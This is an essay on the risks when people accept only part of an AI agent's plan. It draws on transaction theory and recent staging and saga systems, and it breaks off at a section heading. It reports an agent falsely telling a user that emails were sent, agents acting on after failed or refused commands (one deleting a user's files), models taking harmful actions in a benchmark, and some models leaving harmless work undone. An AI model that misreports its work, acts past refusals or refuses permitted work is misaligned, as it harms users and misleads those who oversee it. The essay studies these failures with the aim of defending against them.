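# Consistency risks when people accept only part of an AI agent's plan

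## What goes wrong when only part of a plan is accepted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as those for editing files, writing to databases, booking rooms and sending messages. Many agents show a person the changes they intend before making them. Others make the changes provisionally and let the person keep or discard each one. An *operation* is a change that a person can accept or reject by itself, and a *plan* is the ordered list of operations that an agent proposes for one task. *Partial acceptance* is a person's decision to let only some of a plan's operations take effect. The operations the person accepts form the *accepted set*.

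Operations in a plan tend to depend on one another. A coding agent that renames a function has to change the definition in one file and the calls in several others. A programmer who accepts the new definition but rejects the new calls ends up with a broken program, even though no single edit looked dangerous. The programmer at least gets an error message, but with bookings, payments and emails there may be none, and the person may not notice that the result is one neither they nor the agent intended.

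In the 1970s, database researchers worked on a closely related problem, in which a machine stops halfway through a group of changes. Most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### State, transactions and commit

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, describes a system's *state* as a collection of records and devices whose values can change, together with assertions about which values and changes are allowed. Such an assertion is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold after the changes. A state that breaks an invariant is an *incoherent state*. Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976), in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, give simple examples, such as that two values are equal, or that a counter matches the number of free cells in a table. They add that designers and users never write down most of these assertions, though every program relies on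 them, and that a complete list would be about as large as the system itself.

Eswaran and colleagues explain why a system cannot require its invariants to hold after every change. Partway through a bank transfer, one account has lost the money and the other has not yet received it, so the total is wrong, and no ordering of the two steps avoids this. The system can enforce the invariants only at the end of a group of changes, called a *transaction*. *Atomicity* means that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all. If the machine fails midway, the database undoes whatever the transaction had done.

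*Commit* is the moment when effects become final or visible to others. Gray compares it to a wedding, where the couple may negotiate for years but are bound only when the minister pronounces them married. After commit, nobody can take a transaction back. An employer who has underpaid someone, for example, has to run another transaction to pay the difference, which is called a compensating action. Some effects cannot be undone once they happen, such as Gray's example of a cash dispenser paying out.

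Eswaran and colleagues explicitly assume that each transaction, run alone and to completion, turns one consistent state into another. The programmer has to make this true, and it applies only to the whole transaction. Atomicity then ensures that a transaction never takes effect only in part. Accepting part of a plan deliberately gives up this protection, and in one respect it is worse than a crash, because it allows more possible outcomes. A crash during a six-step sequence leaves only the first few steps done, which gives seven possible outcomes, counting "none" and "all", whereas a person with six checkboxes can leave any of 64 combinations.

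Agents' plans also seldom fit inside one database. Gray described this problem with the example of a human travel agent who deals with airlines, car rental firms and hotels for one customer. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but the airline treats the ticket as a finished transaction that the travel agent cannot abort unilaterally. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that controls when the effects of an AI agent's tool calls become final. It starts from nearly the same trip, with a refundable flight, a hotel with a cancellation fee, a rental car, and a confirmation email that nobody can unsend. It defines a transaction as the smallest unit of the agent's intent whose effects must settle together under one invariant. Somebody has to decide where that unit begins and ends, and a person who can accept or reject each step separately can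 split it.

### Which parts of a plan are safe

A *precondition* is a condition that must hold before an operation can run. In automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, an action is applicable in a state if the state contains all of the action's preconditions. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) repeats this standard definition.

Let s₀ be the starting state, and let a₁, …, aₘ be the operations in some accepted set, in the order in which they stood in the plan. Running a₁ in s₀ gives the state s₁, running a₂ in s₁ gives s₂, and so on up to sₘ. The accepted set is a *safe subset* of the plan if

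- for every k from 1 to m, the precondition of aₖ holds in sₖ₋₁, so that every operation can run; and
- every invariant holds in sₘ.

The invariants have to hold only in sₘ, for the reason the bank transfer illustrates. If the starting state is coherent, the empty set is safe, so a person can always reject everything. The definition doesn't require the accepted set to complete the task, so a safe subset need not be what planning research calls a plan reduction, a subsequence of a plan that still reaches the goal.

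The definition also fits edits that the agent has already made and the person then discards, if discarding works properly. *Baseline* (2025), a system that stores data as a history of operations, defines the correct result of undoing a single past operation as what would have happened if that operation had never occurred and all the later ones still had. According to *Baseline*, deleting the operation from the history does not achieve this, because later operations may depend on its effects.

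Eswaran and colleagues give a minimal example in which the only invariant is that A equals B. A transaction adds 100 to A and then 100 to B. Doing both steps or neither preserves the invariant, but doing only one breaks it. Their companion transaction doubles A and then doubles B. Doing only one of those steps breaks the invariant unless both values start at zero.

So a safe plan can have unsafe parts. Operations that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Each booking is within the budget, but together they cost €1,600. The agent's workflow then cancels the hotel, and the traveller is left with a non-refundable flight. In general, a person therefore can't infer from the safety of one set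 of operations whether a larger or smaller set is safe.

Partial acceptance is hard to test because a plan of n operations has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 64 for six operations and more than a million for twenty. Checking the whole plan covers only one of them. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) recounts that deciding whether any part of a plan can be removed with the goal still reached is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large plan. Planners often use a faster test, which removes one operation along with all the later ones that depend on it and checks whether the rest still works. Real plans are usually small and loosely connected, so the worst case may rarely occur. But an approval screen with twenty independent checkboxes still allows more than a million outcomes, and at best someone has checked a handful of them.

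### Moving a workshop

One example will serve throughout. An organiser has booked venue A for a workshop at €5,000, refundable in full. The calendar names A, and so does the last email to the attendees. The spending limit is €10,500, and it applies to the final bill. The organiser asks an agent to move the workshop to venue B, and the agent proposes six operations:

1. Book B, for €6,000.
2. Change the calendar to B.
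3. Email the attendees about B.
4. Cancel A, for a refund of €5,000.
5. Order catering to B, for €3,500.
6. Hire a projector that is useful anywhere, for €800.

The four invariants are that the venue in the calendar has a booking, the latest email matches the calendar, any catering goes to a venue with a booking, and spending is within the limit.

The full plan is safe. Spending starts at €5,000 and ends at €10,300, B is booked, and the calendar and the email both name B. Several of the intermediate states are incoherent, but this doesn't matter if the plan runs to the end. After operation 1, the organiser is paying for two venues, €11,000 in all, and stays over the limit until the refund in operation 4. Between operations 2 and 3, the calendar and the latest email disagree.

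Each of the six operations can run whether or not the organiser accepts the others. The calendar accepts any text, and the caterer delivers to any address. Partial acceptance can therefore break only the invariants. The table shows what happens to them when the organiser rejects one operation and accepts the other five.

| Rejected operation | Final spending | Broken invariants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book B | €4,300 | The calendar names a venue without a booking, and the catering goes there |
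| 2. Change the calendar | €10,300 | The calendar still names A, which has no booking any more; the latest email names B |
| 3. Email the attendees | €10,300 | The latest email names A and the calendar names B |
| 4. Cancel A | €15,300 | Spending is €4,800 over the limit |
| 5. Order catering | €6,800 | None |
| 6. Hire the projector | €9,500 | None |

Rejecting a single step is safe only if it is step 5 or 6. Rejecting the booking of B is the worst of the six because it leaves the workshop without a venue, even though the spending looks fine at a glance. If the email is rejected, the attendees go to A. This problem is the easiest to overlook because the bookings, the calendar and the bill are all in order.

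Rejecting operation 4 puts the plan over the limit, yet a sensible person might well do it, because keeping A "as a backup" seems to carry no risk. The refund from A was meant to cover most of B. The €10,300 total that the organiser saw on the plan had already subtracted that refund, and without operation 4 the bill is €15,300. Even without the catering and the projector, the two venues come to €11,000, so no accepted set can include B and keep A under this limit.

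Single rejections are also the mildest form of the problem. Only 6 of the 64 subsets are safe, or 14 ignoring the spending limit.

### Four outcomes

Rejecting one operation can stop a later one from running. Suppose the caterer asked for the venue's booking reference. Without operation 1 there would be no reference, so operation 5 would fail and somebody would see an error message. This kind of failure is fairly benign because it is visible at once.

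But it depends on the later operation checking its precondition, and some operations do not. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes what happened when Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked and issued the moves. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. Gupta had not rejected anything, but a user who accepted the moves and rejected the creation of the folder would have run the same commands against the same missing folder.

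When every operation runs but an invariant breaks, there may be no visible error. Four of the six single rejections in the workshop end this way. Trofimov and Novikov describe a case very close to rejecting the booking of B but accepting the email about it. One branch of an agent's work reserves a room, another sends invitations naming that room, and then the system cancels the first branch and releases the reservation. Each call worked correctly, but the invitations name a room that nobody has reserved. They trace the eight anomalies in their catalogue, including this one, to retries, parallel work, lost confirmations and outsiders who react too early. They don't list a person's rejection as a cause, but it leads to the same kind of state.

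Accepting only part of a plan can also leave the state coherent but the task unfinished. A workshop without a projector satisfies all four invariants, and so does one without lunch. A planning program would treat either result as a failure because the goal is not reached. The organiser may have intended it, since people reject operations they do not want. A safeguard that treated every unfinished task as an error would therefore defeat the purpose of asking. Trofimov and Novikov make a similar distinction by excluding from their catalogue any step that the agent omitted.

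The distinction between an incoherent state and an unfinished task depends on which invariants have been written down. If the email in operation 3 promised lunch, rejecting the catering would make the email false, but this would count as an incoherent state only if someone had written down that emails must be true. Eswaran and colleagues thought that people never write most such conditions down. There is little reason to think that people who approve an agent's plans do better, so some states that look harmlessly incomplete will violate an invariant that nobody stated.

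Lastly, even when the state is coherent, the agent can go on as if its rejected operations had taken effect. This happens when its record of its own actions and the replies it received does not mention the rejection. Suppose the organiser rejects the catering, which is safe, and the next day asks for three vegetarian meals. The agent tries to amend an order that does not exist, or reports that lunch is settled. A request on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Give The Agent Context About Reversions (undos)*, describes an everyday case. The user undoes an agent's changes and asks for a different approach, but the agent tries to undo the same changes again and fails because the files no longer contain them. This is one user's complaint about Claude Opus 4.5, an older model by now.

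Researchers have recorded the same confusion after failures. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where long agent tasks break down, describes an agent whose command the system refuses for lack of permission. The agent misses the refusal and issues further commands that depend on the change it never made. Among machine errors, a refused permission is one of the closest to a person's refusal. *HINTBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs that go wrong without any attacker, includes a case with a planted fault. An agent moves a team meeting by half an hour, fails to email the participants because the mail server is down, and then tells the user that everyone has the new time. The calendar no longer matches what the participants were last told, and the user has no reason to retry the email.

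Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a mismatch in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They froze an agent just after it had written something to the database of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They then independently varied whether the agent's record showed the write as a success or a failure and whether the database actually contained it. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, took over in 1,040 runs across 65 families of tasks. When the write was absent, the models completed 45% of the tasks if the record showed a failure and 28% if it showed a success, a difference of 17 points (95% interval roughly 10 to 25). Even when the record falsely showed a success, the models repeated the missing request in about half of the runs.

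The opposite mistake can lead an agent to repeat an operation. In the tasks where the write had added a row to the database, a false report of failure led Claude Sonnet 5 to add the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the record correctly showed a success. An agent that mistakes a completed booking of B for a rejected one may book B twice.

It is uncertain how far this finding applies to partial acceptance, because Pakhomov and colleagues created the mismatch themselves and no person in the experiment rejected anything. Their failure message also stated that no data had changed, while the success message was the app's ordinary reply, so the wording may account for part of the difference. That possibility is somewhat encouraging for designers of approval screens. They can easily add a plain note to the agent's record that the person rejected the operation and nothing changed, although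 this would not help the attendees waiting outside venue A.

There are five views on how to keep partial acceptance from leaving an incoherent state: people should accept or reject a plan as a whole; people should accept it step by step and compensate afterwards; the agent should declare which of its operations depend on each other and which belong together; software should check whether the resulting state meets certain conditions; and designers should make operations safe in any combination.

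## The case for accepting or rejecting a plan as a whole

If the organiser can only accept or reject the whole plan, the workshop has two possible outcomes instead of 64, and both are safe. The agent worked out six operations that fit together. Carrying them out involves intermediate states, such as the organiser paying for two venues or the calendar disagreeing with the email. The agent never proposed leaving the workshop in any of these states, but an approval screen with six checkboxes makes each one a possible final outcome.

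A person who judges one operation at a time is also unlikely to notice harm that comes from a combination. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 office tasks around such harms. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to one page, the hot tub is 40 °C. According to another, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Annotators who looked at single pages flagged 2 of 144 from the harmful versions of the tasks and 3 of 144 from the harmless versions, so they could not tell the two apart. When two annotators judged whole tasks, they declined to carry out the harmful request in all 144 judgments, although in half of these an email explained the danger.

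This experiment is only a loose parallel, because its pages are material an agent reads, whereas a plan consists of operations an agent proposes. It also shows that an agent can see the relevant information and still act harmfully. The agents opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs, yet the general-purpose open-weight and flagship models, such as Kimi-K3, still took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and the other proprietary models stayed at or below 3.6%, in several cases partly by leaving harmless work undone.

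Software checks on each step have the same difficulty. *RegHarness* (2026), a system in which a language model writes programs to control a robot, includes a run in which the robot should have moved a can of tomato sauce but took a bottle instead. All eight steps passed their own checks, and only an audit of the finished task found the mistake.

The case for accepting a plan as a whole assumes that the plan is good. In an ordinary database, the programmer makes sure that each transaction is correct, but nobody has done this for a plan that an agent has just generated. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes an agent that replans a family's Thanksgiving after the father's flight is delayed. The new schedule is well formed, but it assumes off-peak driving times during rush hour and leaves out the trip to pick up Grandma. An ordinary transaction system would commit all of it. Whole-plan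 acceptance therefore needs a check on the whole plan and a way to hold back its effects until the check is finished.

### Holding effects back until the check

*Staging* means holding effects back, or applying them to a private copy, until the decision to commit. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies staging to everything an agent does during a task. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note and drafts a Slack message to the engineers on call. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but if the summary includes the key, the message leaks it.

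Cordon handles the task as follows:

1. It intercepts each tool call after the agent has filled in the details and before anything has changed.
2. It applies changes to files to a private copy. The agent reads from this copy and so sees its own edits, but nobody else does.
3. It puts messages, network requests and other external effects in an outbox, where they wait unsent.
4. It records which earlier results each new result came from. The Slack message leads back through the summary to the log, even if the summary has reworded the secret.
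5. At the end it checks the private copy, the outbox and the record together against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. If they pass, it updates the real files and sends the messages. If they fail, it discards both.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows, made by pairing each of nine kinds of existing defence with each of five kinds of risk, such as leaking a disguised secret or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent did the harmful thing in all 45. Adapters that imitate existing defences, such as rules for single tool calls and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers built the workflows around the kind of multi-step risk it was designed to catch, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Still, the adapters' failures show how much a defence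 misses when it checks only one part of a task. Cordon also did not interfere with ordinary work, as the agent did about as well with it as without it on two standard benchmarks.

Rejecting a staged plan is quick. In 15 trials with scripted failures, Chen and colleagues measured a median of 4.17 milliseconds for undoing the agent's changes, and work could resume correctly every time. Git's restore and reset commands ignore files that Git does not track, so they left a median of 73 differences, and work could not resume in any trial. When a cleanup command was added, work could resume in 12 of the 15 trials.

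It is less clear what Cordon does when a person approves only some of the effects. Chen and colleagues define validity for the transaction as a whole, but the commit step releases the "approved" effects, and each approval covers a single action. They describe no step that rechecks validity for the approved part. One of their rules requires a denial to restore every local change, which would make a refusal all-or-nothing, at least for files. The gap could matter a good deal for external effects. Suppose the workshop plan passed validation and Cordon then released whatever the organiser approved. If the organiser declined to cancel A, the other five operations would still go out and break the spending limit.

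The experiments do not settle whether a plan should be accepted or rejected as a whole. Chen and colleagues ran the 45 workflows under three approval policies, called approve, reject and mixed. For the mixed policy, they report the average running time (31.1 seconds, against 25.6 without Cordon), the number of model calls and tokens, and the number of approval events (40). They do not report whether the resulting states were coherent.

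A stricter approach is to tie each approval to an exact list of changes. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has permission to mark an invoice as paid. The update sets off a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically when data changes, which inserts a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, makes the update inside an open database transaction, lists everything that changed, and commits only if the list matches the approved one exactly. Because the notification isn't on the approved list, EffectMatch undoes both changes. On twelve business tasks, it let every clean run through and rejected the result in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

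EffectMatch also binds an approval to one version of the plan and one state of the data. If the company blocks the vendor after someone approves the payment, the approval lapses. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss partial acceptance, but their rule could sensibly extend to it. A plan with one operation removed is a different plan, so the earlier approval should no longer count.

### When the effects may become final

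An outbox suits emails better than bookings, because a booking held there has no confirmation number and the room may be gone by the time the organiser approves it. Atomix, a system Mohammadi and colleagues built for trips like the one in the first section, therefore treats effects differently depending on how hard they are to undo.

| Class of effect | Example | While the plan runs | On commit | If the plan is abandoned |
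|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bufferable | A change to data in memory | Waits | Takes effect | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | A hotel reservation | Happens at once | Becomes final | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Irreversible | An email | Waits, and the agent learns that it is queued | Goes out | Atomix discards it |

This gives up the original argument's claim that only the end state is visible, because the hotel sees the reservation before anyone has decided to keep it.

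Atomix commits a transaction only after it has been marked complete. The program that runs the agent does this by *sealing* the transaction once every pending call has returned or been cancelled. If another effect arrives after that, Atomix aborts the whole transaction.

Atomix then checks that no earlier work is still going on with the same resources. It gives each piece of work a number, called an epoch, that marks its place in the order. For each resource r, such as a hotel reservation or a customer's order, it keeps a marker, frontier(r), which shows how far the earlier work on r has finished. Let R(T) be the set of resources that the transaction T has read or may change, and let e(T) be the highest epoch recorded in T. The commit rule is that T can commit only if

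frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

If someone else has meanwhile changed data that T had read, T aborts and tries again on the new data.

None of this tests whether the result makes sense. To test that, a developer can add a *pre-commit hook*, which checks the sealed transaction just before it commits. When Mohammadi and colleagues tried to commit 22 transactions with invalid content, Atomix committed all 22 without a hook and none with one. Accepting plans as a whole therefore still requires someone to write down the invariants, but software has to check them only once, at the end.

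The main experiment ran GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks cleanly, while six of the seven alternatives completed 0% to 7%. The seventh, which returns to a saved checkpoint and replays the work, completed 53%, or one task fewer than Atomix. This experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer Atomix to checkpoints.

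In one test, an agent tried 500 times to send an email as part of a transaction that should not have gone through. Atomix blocked all 500 emails, while checkpoint replay let 200 through and a method based on compensating actions let 400 through. All three delivered all 500 legitimate emails in a control test. Two other methods also blocked every unwanted email, but they needed more code for each tool. This protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the emails, 300 of the 500 were sent. Even with correct labels, Atomix cannot guarantee that several irreversible effects all happen or all fail.

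The attempts most relevant to partial acceptance are those in which a veto stopped the transaction just before commit, since a veto is the experiment's closest equivalent to a person's refusal. In those attempts, every method except the one without transactions held the email back. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints and compensating actions came from crashes, timeouts and conflicts. If the only concern is that a person might refuse, a simple queue of unsent emails may work nearly as well.

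### Branches that merge all at once

Staging works best when one system holds everything the plan changes and can keep two versions of it. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, a commercial data platform called Bauplan. People and agents use it to run pipelines, in which each table is computed from earlier ones. Suppose a pipeline computes a parent table, a child table from the parent, and a grandchild table from the child. The first run succeeds and leaves the versions P\*, C\* and G\*. The second run writes a new parent, P\*\*, and crashes. Each table is intact, but anyone who reads the data now gets {P\*\*, C\*, G\*}, a mixture that no run was meant to produce and that a dashboard cannot detect.

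Bauplan avoids this by opening a temporary branch for each run, much as programmers do with code in Git. The pipeline writes its tables to the branch, and the platform tests them. If there are no errors, the platform merges the branch into the main version, and all the new tables appear together. If something fails, the main version stays as it was, and the branch remains available for debugging. Sheng and colleagues describe this design as turning a partial failure into a total one.

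The merge is also a natural place for human review. In *GitLake* (2026), Sheng, Wang and colleagues describe a workflow in which agents work freely on branches, but a person must inspect and approve each merge into the main version. Branches can be created fast enough for this, with 95% taking no more than about 80 milliseconds, and only about ten merges in 100,000 run into a conflict. The team expects reviewers to become the bottleneck, because agents can produce branches much faster than people can read them.

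Partial results can still reach the main version even when every merge is atomic. Sheng and colleagues modelled their design in Alloy, a tool that searches small models for counterexamples, and found one. In it, a run fails and leaves behind a branch with the new parent table but not the new child. An agent starts its own branch from there, does some unrelated work and merges the result, which brings the half-finished data into the main version. Hiding failed branches would prevent this, but it would also stop agents from repairing a failed run without starting over.

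The same inconsistency can also arise more simply, even after an atomic merge. *GitLake* includes a command that returns a single table to an earlier version. If someone used it on the child table alone after a successful merge, the new parent table would again be paired with an old child table.

### What one bad operation costs

Suppose the organiser likes everything in the workshop plan except the projector. Under whole-plan acceptance, they must either give up the new venue or pay €800 for a projector nobody needs. Six subsets of the plan are safe, but only two of them are available under this rule. It rules out moving to the new venue without the projector, the catering or both.

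Most people in this position would probably pay for the projector. That is harmless enough at €800, but a dangerous operation can be approved the same way when it is bundled with nine useful ones that the person does not want to lose. Defenders of whole-plan approval can reply that it prompts people only once. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that people who face too many prompts start to click "approve" by reflex.

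The organiser could also send the plan back and ask for the same thing without the projector. This works well for a plan of six operations, but it takes another round of work, and the agent may change more than the organiser asked. Grandma's trip disappeared in a revision like this. The organiser therefore has to read the whole new plan, including the parts that were fine before.

### Where a transaction should end

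The usual reply to the objection is to keep transactions small. Mohammadi and colleagues say a transaction should normally cover one phase of an agent's work, more than a single tool call but less than a long workflow. The projector would then have its own transaction, which the organiser could reject without affecting the rest.

Other designers have chosen different units for a transaction. Cordon's covers a whole task, and Bauplan's covers one run of a pipeline. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) defines a transaction as a bounded series of steps towards a task, which commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves every invariant. The paper's data-analysis agent, however, uses transactions much smaller than a whole task. It explores the data, runs some code and validates the result, and if validation fails, it discards that attempt and tries again. The agent scored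 90.0% on one part of a benchmark, but only 78.3% when failed attempts could affect its files and memory. Scores on these tasks varied a lot from run to run, so the exact difference is uncertain. No person approved anything in this experiment either, but it suggests that small transactions can be useful even within a much larger task.

Long transactions also delay other people's work. *ATCC* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes data agents that alternate between querying a database and reasoning about the results. If the database locks the data throughout, everyone else has to wait. When Mohammadi and colleagues put all their agents behind a single lock, the average wait rose from 45 milliseconds with four agents to 2.4 seconds with 64, even though the agents were working on different things. The planning pauses in the larger test lasted only 50 milliseconds, whereas a person who delays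 reviewing a plan could hold the lock for an hour. Without a lock, the data may change between the check and the commit, so *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) requires that a successful check stay protected until the system acts on it.

There are good reasons to keep transactions small, but the invariants limit how small they can be. In the workshop example, the first four operations clearly belong together. If they form one transaction and the catering and the projector are two more, the organiser has eight options. These include all six safe subsets, but also two in which the caterer delivers lunch to B while the workshop stays at A. Putting the catering in the same transaction as the move removes those two, but also removes the option of moving to B without lunch.

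No other division does better, because splitting a plan into k transactions that a person can accept or reject independently always gives 2ᵏ outcomes, and the workshop has six safe ones, which is not a power of two. Any such split must therefore either allow an unsafe outcome or forbid a safe one. This happens because the catering makes sense only if the organiser books B, while B is worth booking with or without catering.

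## The case for accepting step by step and compensating afterwards

An organiser who accepts a plan as a whole has to decide on every step before any has been carried out. An agent can instead carry out each step as soon as the organiser accepts it. If a later rejection spoils the result, the agent repairs it with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking or sending a correction. Once the room at B is booked, nobody else can take it while the organiser thinks about lunch, and the organiser decides on each step knowing how the earlier ones went.

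### Sagas

The standard version of this idea comes from *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which deals with database transactions that last for hours or days, sometimes because the program pauses for a person's input. Locking the data for that long would keep everyone else waiting. In one example, a customer reserves seats on several flights, and the program pauses after each reservation. Once the customer has a seat on one flight, there is no reason to keep that flight's records locked, but the customer still wants either all the seats or none.

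A *saga* splits the long transaction into shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ, which commit one after another. Each of them, except possibly the last, has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system guarantees that it will run either

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, for some j from 0 to n − 1,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

A compensating transaction makes up for the original without necessarily restoring the earlier state. To cancel a seat reservation, for example, it subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the old number would erase every booking other customers had made in the meantime.

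Undoing the completed steps in this way is called *backward recovery*. *Forward recovery* means carrying on from a save-point, a stored record of how far the program had got. Suppose there is a save-point after T₂ and the machine crashes during T₄. The system aborts T₄, runs C₃, and starts again from T₃. If there is a save-point before every step, and every step eventually succeeds when retried, a saga doesn't need compensating transactions. That is a reasonable assumption about crashes, but it doesn't work for a person's refusal, because nobody would want an agent that kept asking to cancel A until the organiser gave in.

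Garcia-Molina and Salem also assume that each short transaction preserves the database's consistency by itself. Sagas therefore suit tasks made of fairly independent steps, such as paying interest on one bank account after another. The workshop plan does not meet this condition, because it passes through several incoherent states. A single transaction would hide these states, but a saga leaves them visible to others for as long as the organiser takes to answer the next question.

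A saga also treats every partial result as a failure. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe the rule against leaving the steps unfinished as an "application constraint", separate from the database's own constraints. But a person who accepts part of a plan often wants a partial result, such as a workshop without lunch.

The guarantee therefore covers much less than partial acceptance needs. It deals with a plan cut short, and ensures that either every step has happened or none has, apart from whatever the repairs leave behind. If the organiser rejects the catering but still wants the projector, the steps that run are T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ and T₆, and the guarantee doesn't cover a sequence with a gap in the middle. Later work relaxed the all-or-nothing ending somewhat. *Semantics and Architecture of Global Transaction Support in Workflow Environments*, for example, extends sagas with savepoints that allow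 partial compensation, so a workflow need not go back to its start.

Gaps are harder because a later operation may rely on the one that the person withdraws. An ordinary saga avoids this problem by always undoing later steps first. A similar problem can arise when Garcia-Molina and Salem let parts of a saga run in parallel. If T₂ has read data that T₁ wrote in a parallel process, their rules do not require the system to compensate for T₂ first, so T₂ can temporarily remain in effect after the system has undone T₁. A saga that is backing out goes on to undo T₂ as well, but under partial acceptance the person may want to keep it.

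### When it is correct to withdraw one operation

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives a condition that does apply to gaps. Let T be the operation to withdraw, C its compensating action, and D the other operations that T may have affected. If all of them run from a state s₀, with C somewhere after T, the compensation is *sound* when the operations in D could have produced the resulting state from s₀ by themselves. This is close to the standard that *Baseline* sets for undoing a past operation.

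There is a simple way to make sure of soundness. Suppose that running C immediately after T restores the state exactly, and that C *commutes* with every operation d in D, which means that running C before d gives the same result as running it after. Then C can be moved back past the others one at a time:

T, d₁, d₂, C = T, d₁, C, d₂ = T, C, d₁, d₂ = d₁, d₂.

Adding and subtracting reservations works like this as long as the plane has free seats. But suppose T takes the last seat and the airline turns away the next customer. Cancelling T frees the seat, but that customer still has no ticket, and would have had one if T had never run. The compensation is therefore unsound, even though the number of reservations may be valid.

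Even a sound compensation can leave an incoherent state. Suppose all six operations in the workshop plan have run and the organiser then withdraws only the booking of B. A sound compensation produces the same state as rejecting operation 1 at the start, which leaves the workshop without a venue. Soundness ensures that the withdrawn operation leaves no trace, but not that the remaining operations form a safe subset, so an agent that fills gaps by compensation has to ensure both.

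Most real bookings also cannot meet strict soundness, because a cancellation fee counts as a trace. Korth and colleagues allow for this by defining several kinds of correct compensation, from an exact undo to actions designed for one application. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the field, finds a "plethora" of competing formalisms and no accepted theory, and notes that reversal is often impossible when a system deals with the real world.

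### Pivots and spheres

In the early 1990s, database researchers began to classify steps by whether they can be compensated for or retried. A *compensatable* step has a compensating action. A *retriable* step will eventually succeed if the system keeps trying. A *pivot* is neither, and once it has committed, the task can only go forward. The system can always bring a task to a proper end if the compensatable steps come first, then one pivot, then only retriable steps. If something fails before the pivot, the system undoes the earlier steps, and if something fails afterwards, it retries until the task is finished.

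Cancelling A is probably the pivot of the workshop plan, because somebody else may book the room within the hour and the agent could not then get it back. Changing the calendar and emailing the attendees are retriable in the technical sense, since a mail server that is down will come back up. But the classification covers only failures, not refusals. If the organiser agrees to cancel A and then refuses to send the email, the task is past its pivot and retrying will not complete it. An agent that asks for approval step by step therefore needs answers about all the later steps before it reaches the pivot.

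*Supporting Business Transactions via Partial Backward Recovery in Workflow Management Systems* (Leymann, 1995) limits how much a system has to undo by grouping workflow steps into *spheres of joint compensation*. Either all the steps in a sphere complete, or the system compensates for every one that has run. Steps outside the sphere stay as they are. If operations 1 to 4 form a sphere and the projector is outside it, the organiser can abandon the move and still have the projector.

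The catering is as hard to place here as it was with small transactions. If it is outside the sphere, undoing the move leaves the caterer delivering to B, but if it is inside, rejecting lunch also undoes the move.

### The workshop, one step at a time

Suppose the agent asks for approval before each operation. The organiser accepts the first three and then declines to cancel A, thinking it would make a good backup. The agent sees that the organiser can't afford both venues and undoes the earlier steps in reverse order. B charges €300 for cancelling.

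| Event | Spending | Calendar | Latest email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan starts | €5,000 | A | A |
| 1. Book B | €11,000 | A | A |
| 2. Change the calendar | €11,000 | B | A |
| 3. Email the attendees | €11,000 | B | B |
| The organiser rejects operation 4 | €11,000 | B | B |
| Undo 3: send a correction | €11,000 | B | A |
| Undo 2: change the calendar back | €11,000 | A | A |
| Undo 1: cancel B | €5,300 | A | A |

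All four invariants hold at the end, so the repair has worked. The organiser keeps A, but has lost €300 and sent the attendees two emails about a move that never took place. If the organiser had rejected the whole plan at the start, they would have the same venue without the fee or the emails.

The agent has also undone three operations that the organiser explicitly accepted. Perhaps the organiser wanted that, but someone who learns that keeping A means losing B might prefer to cancel A. A saga handles a rejection like any other failure, so it undoes the operations without offering that choice. It would be better for the agent to explain the conflict and offer both options before it sends a second email.

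The compensation may fail as well, for instance if B's cancellation page is down. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that the system can then neither finish the task nor back out of it. They suggest writing a second, different version of the compensating program, or having a programmer repair the problem by hand, which they call practical but inelegant. Here the organiser is already involved and can phone the venue.

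### Agent systems that compensate

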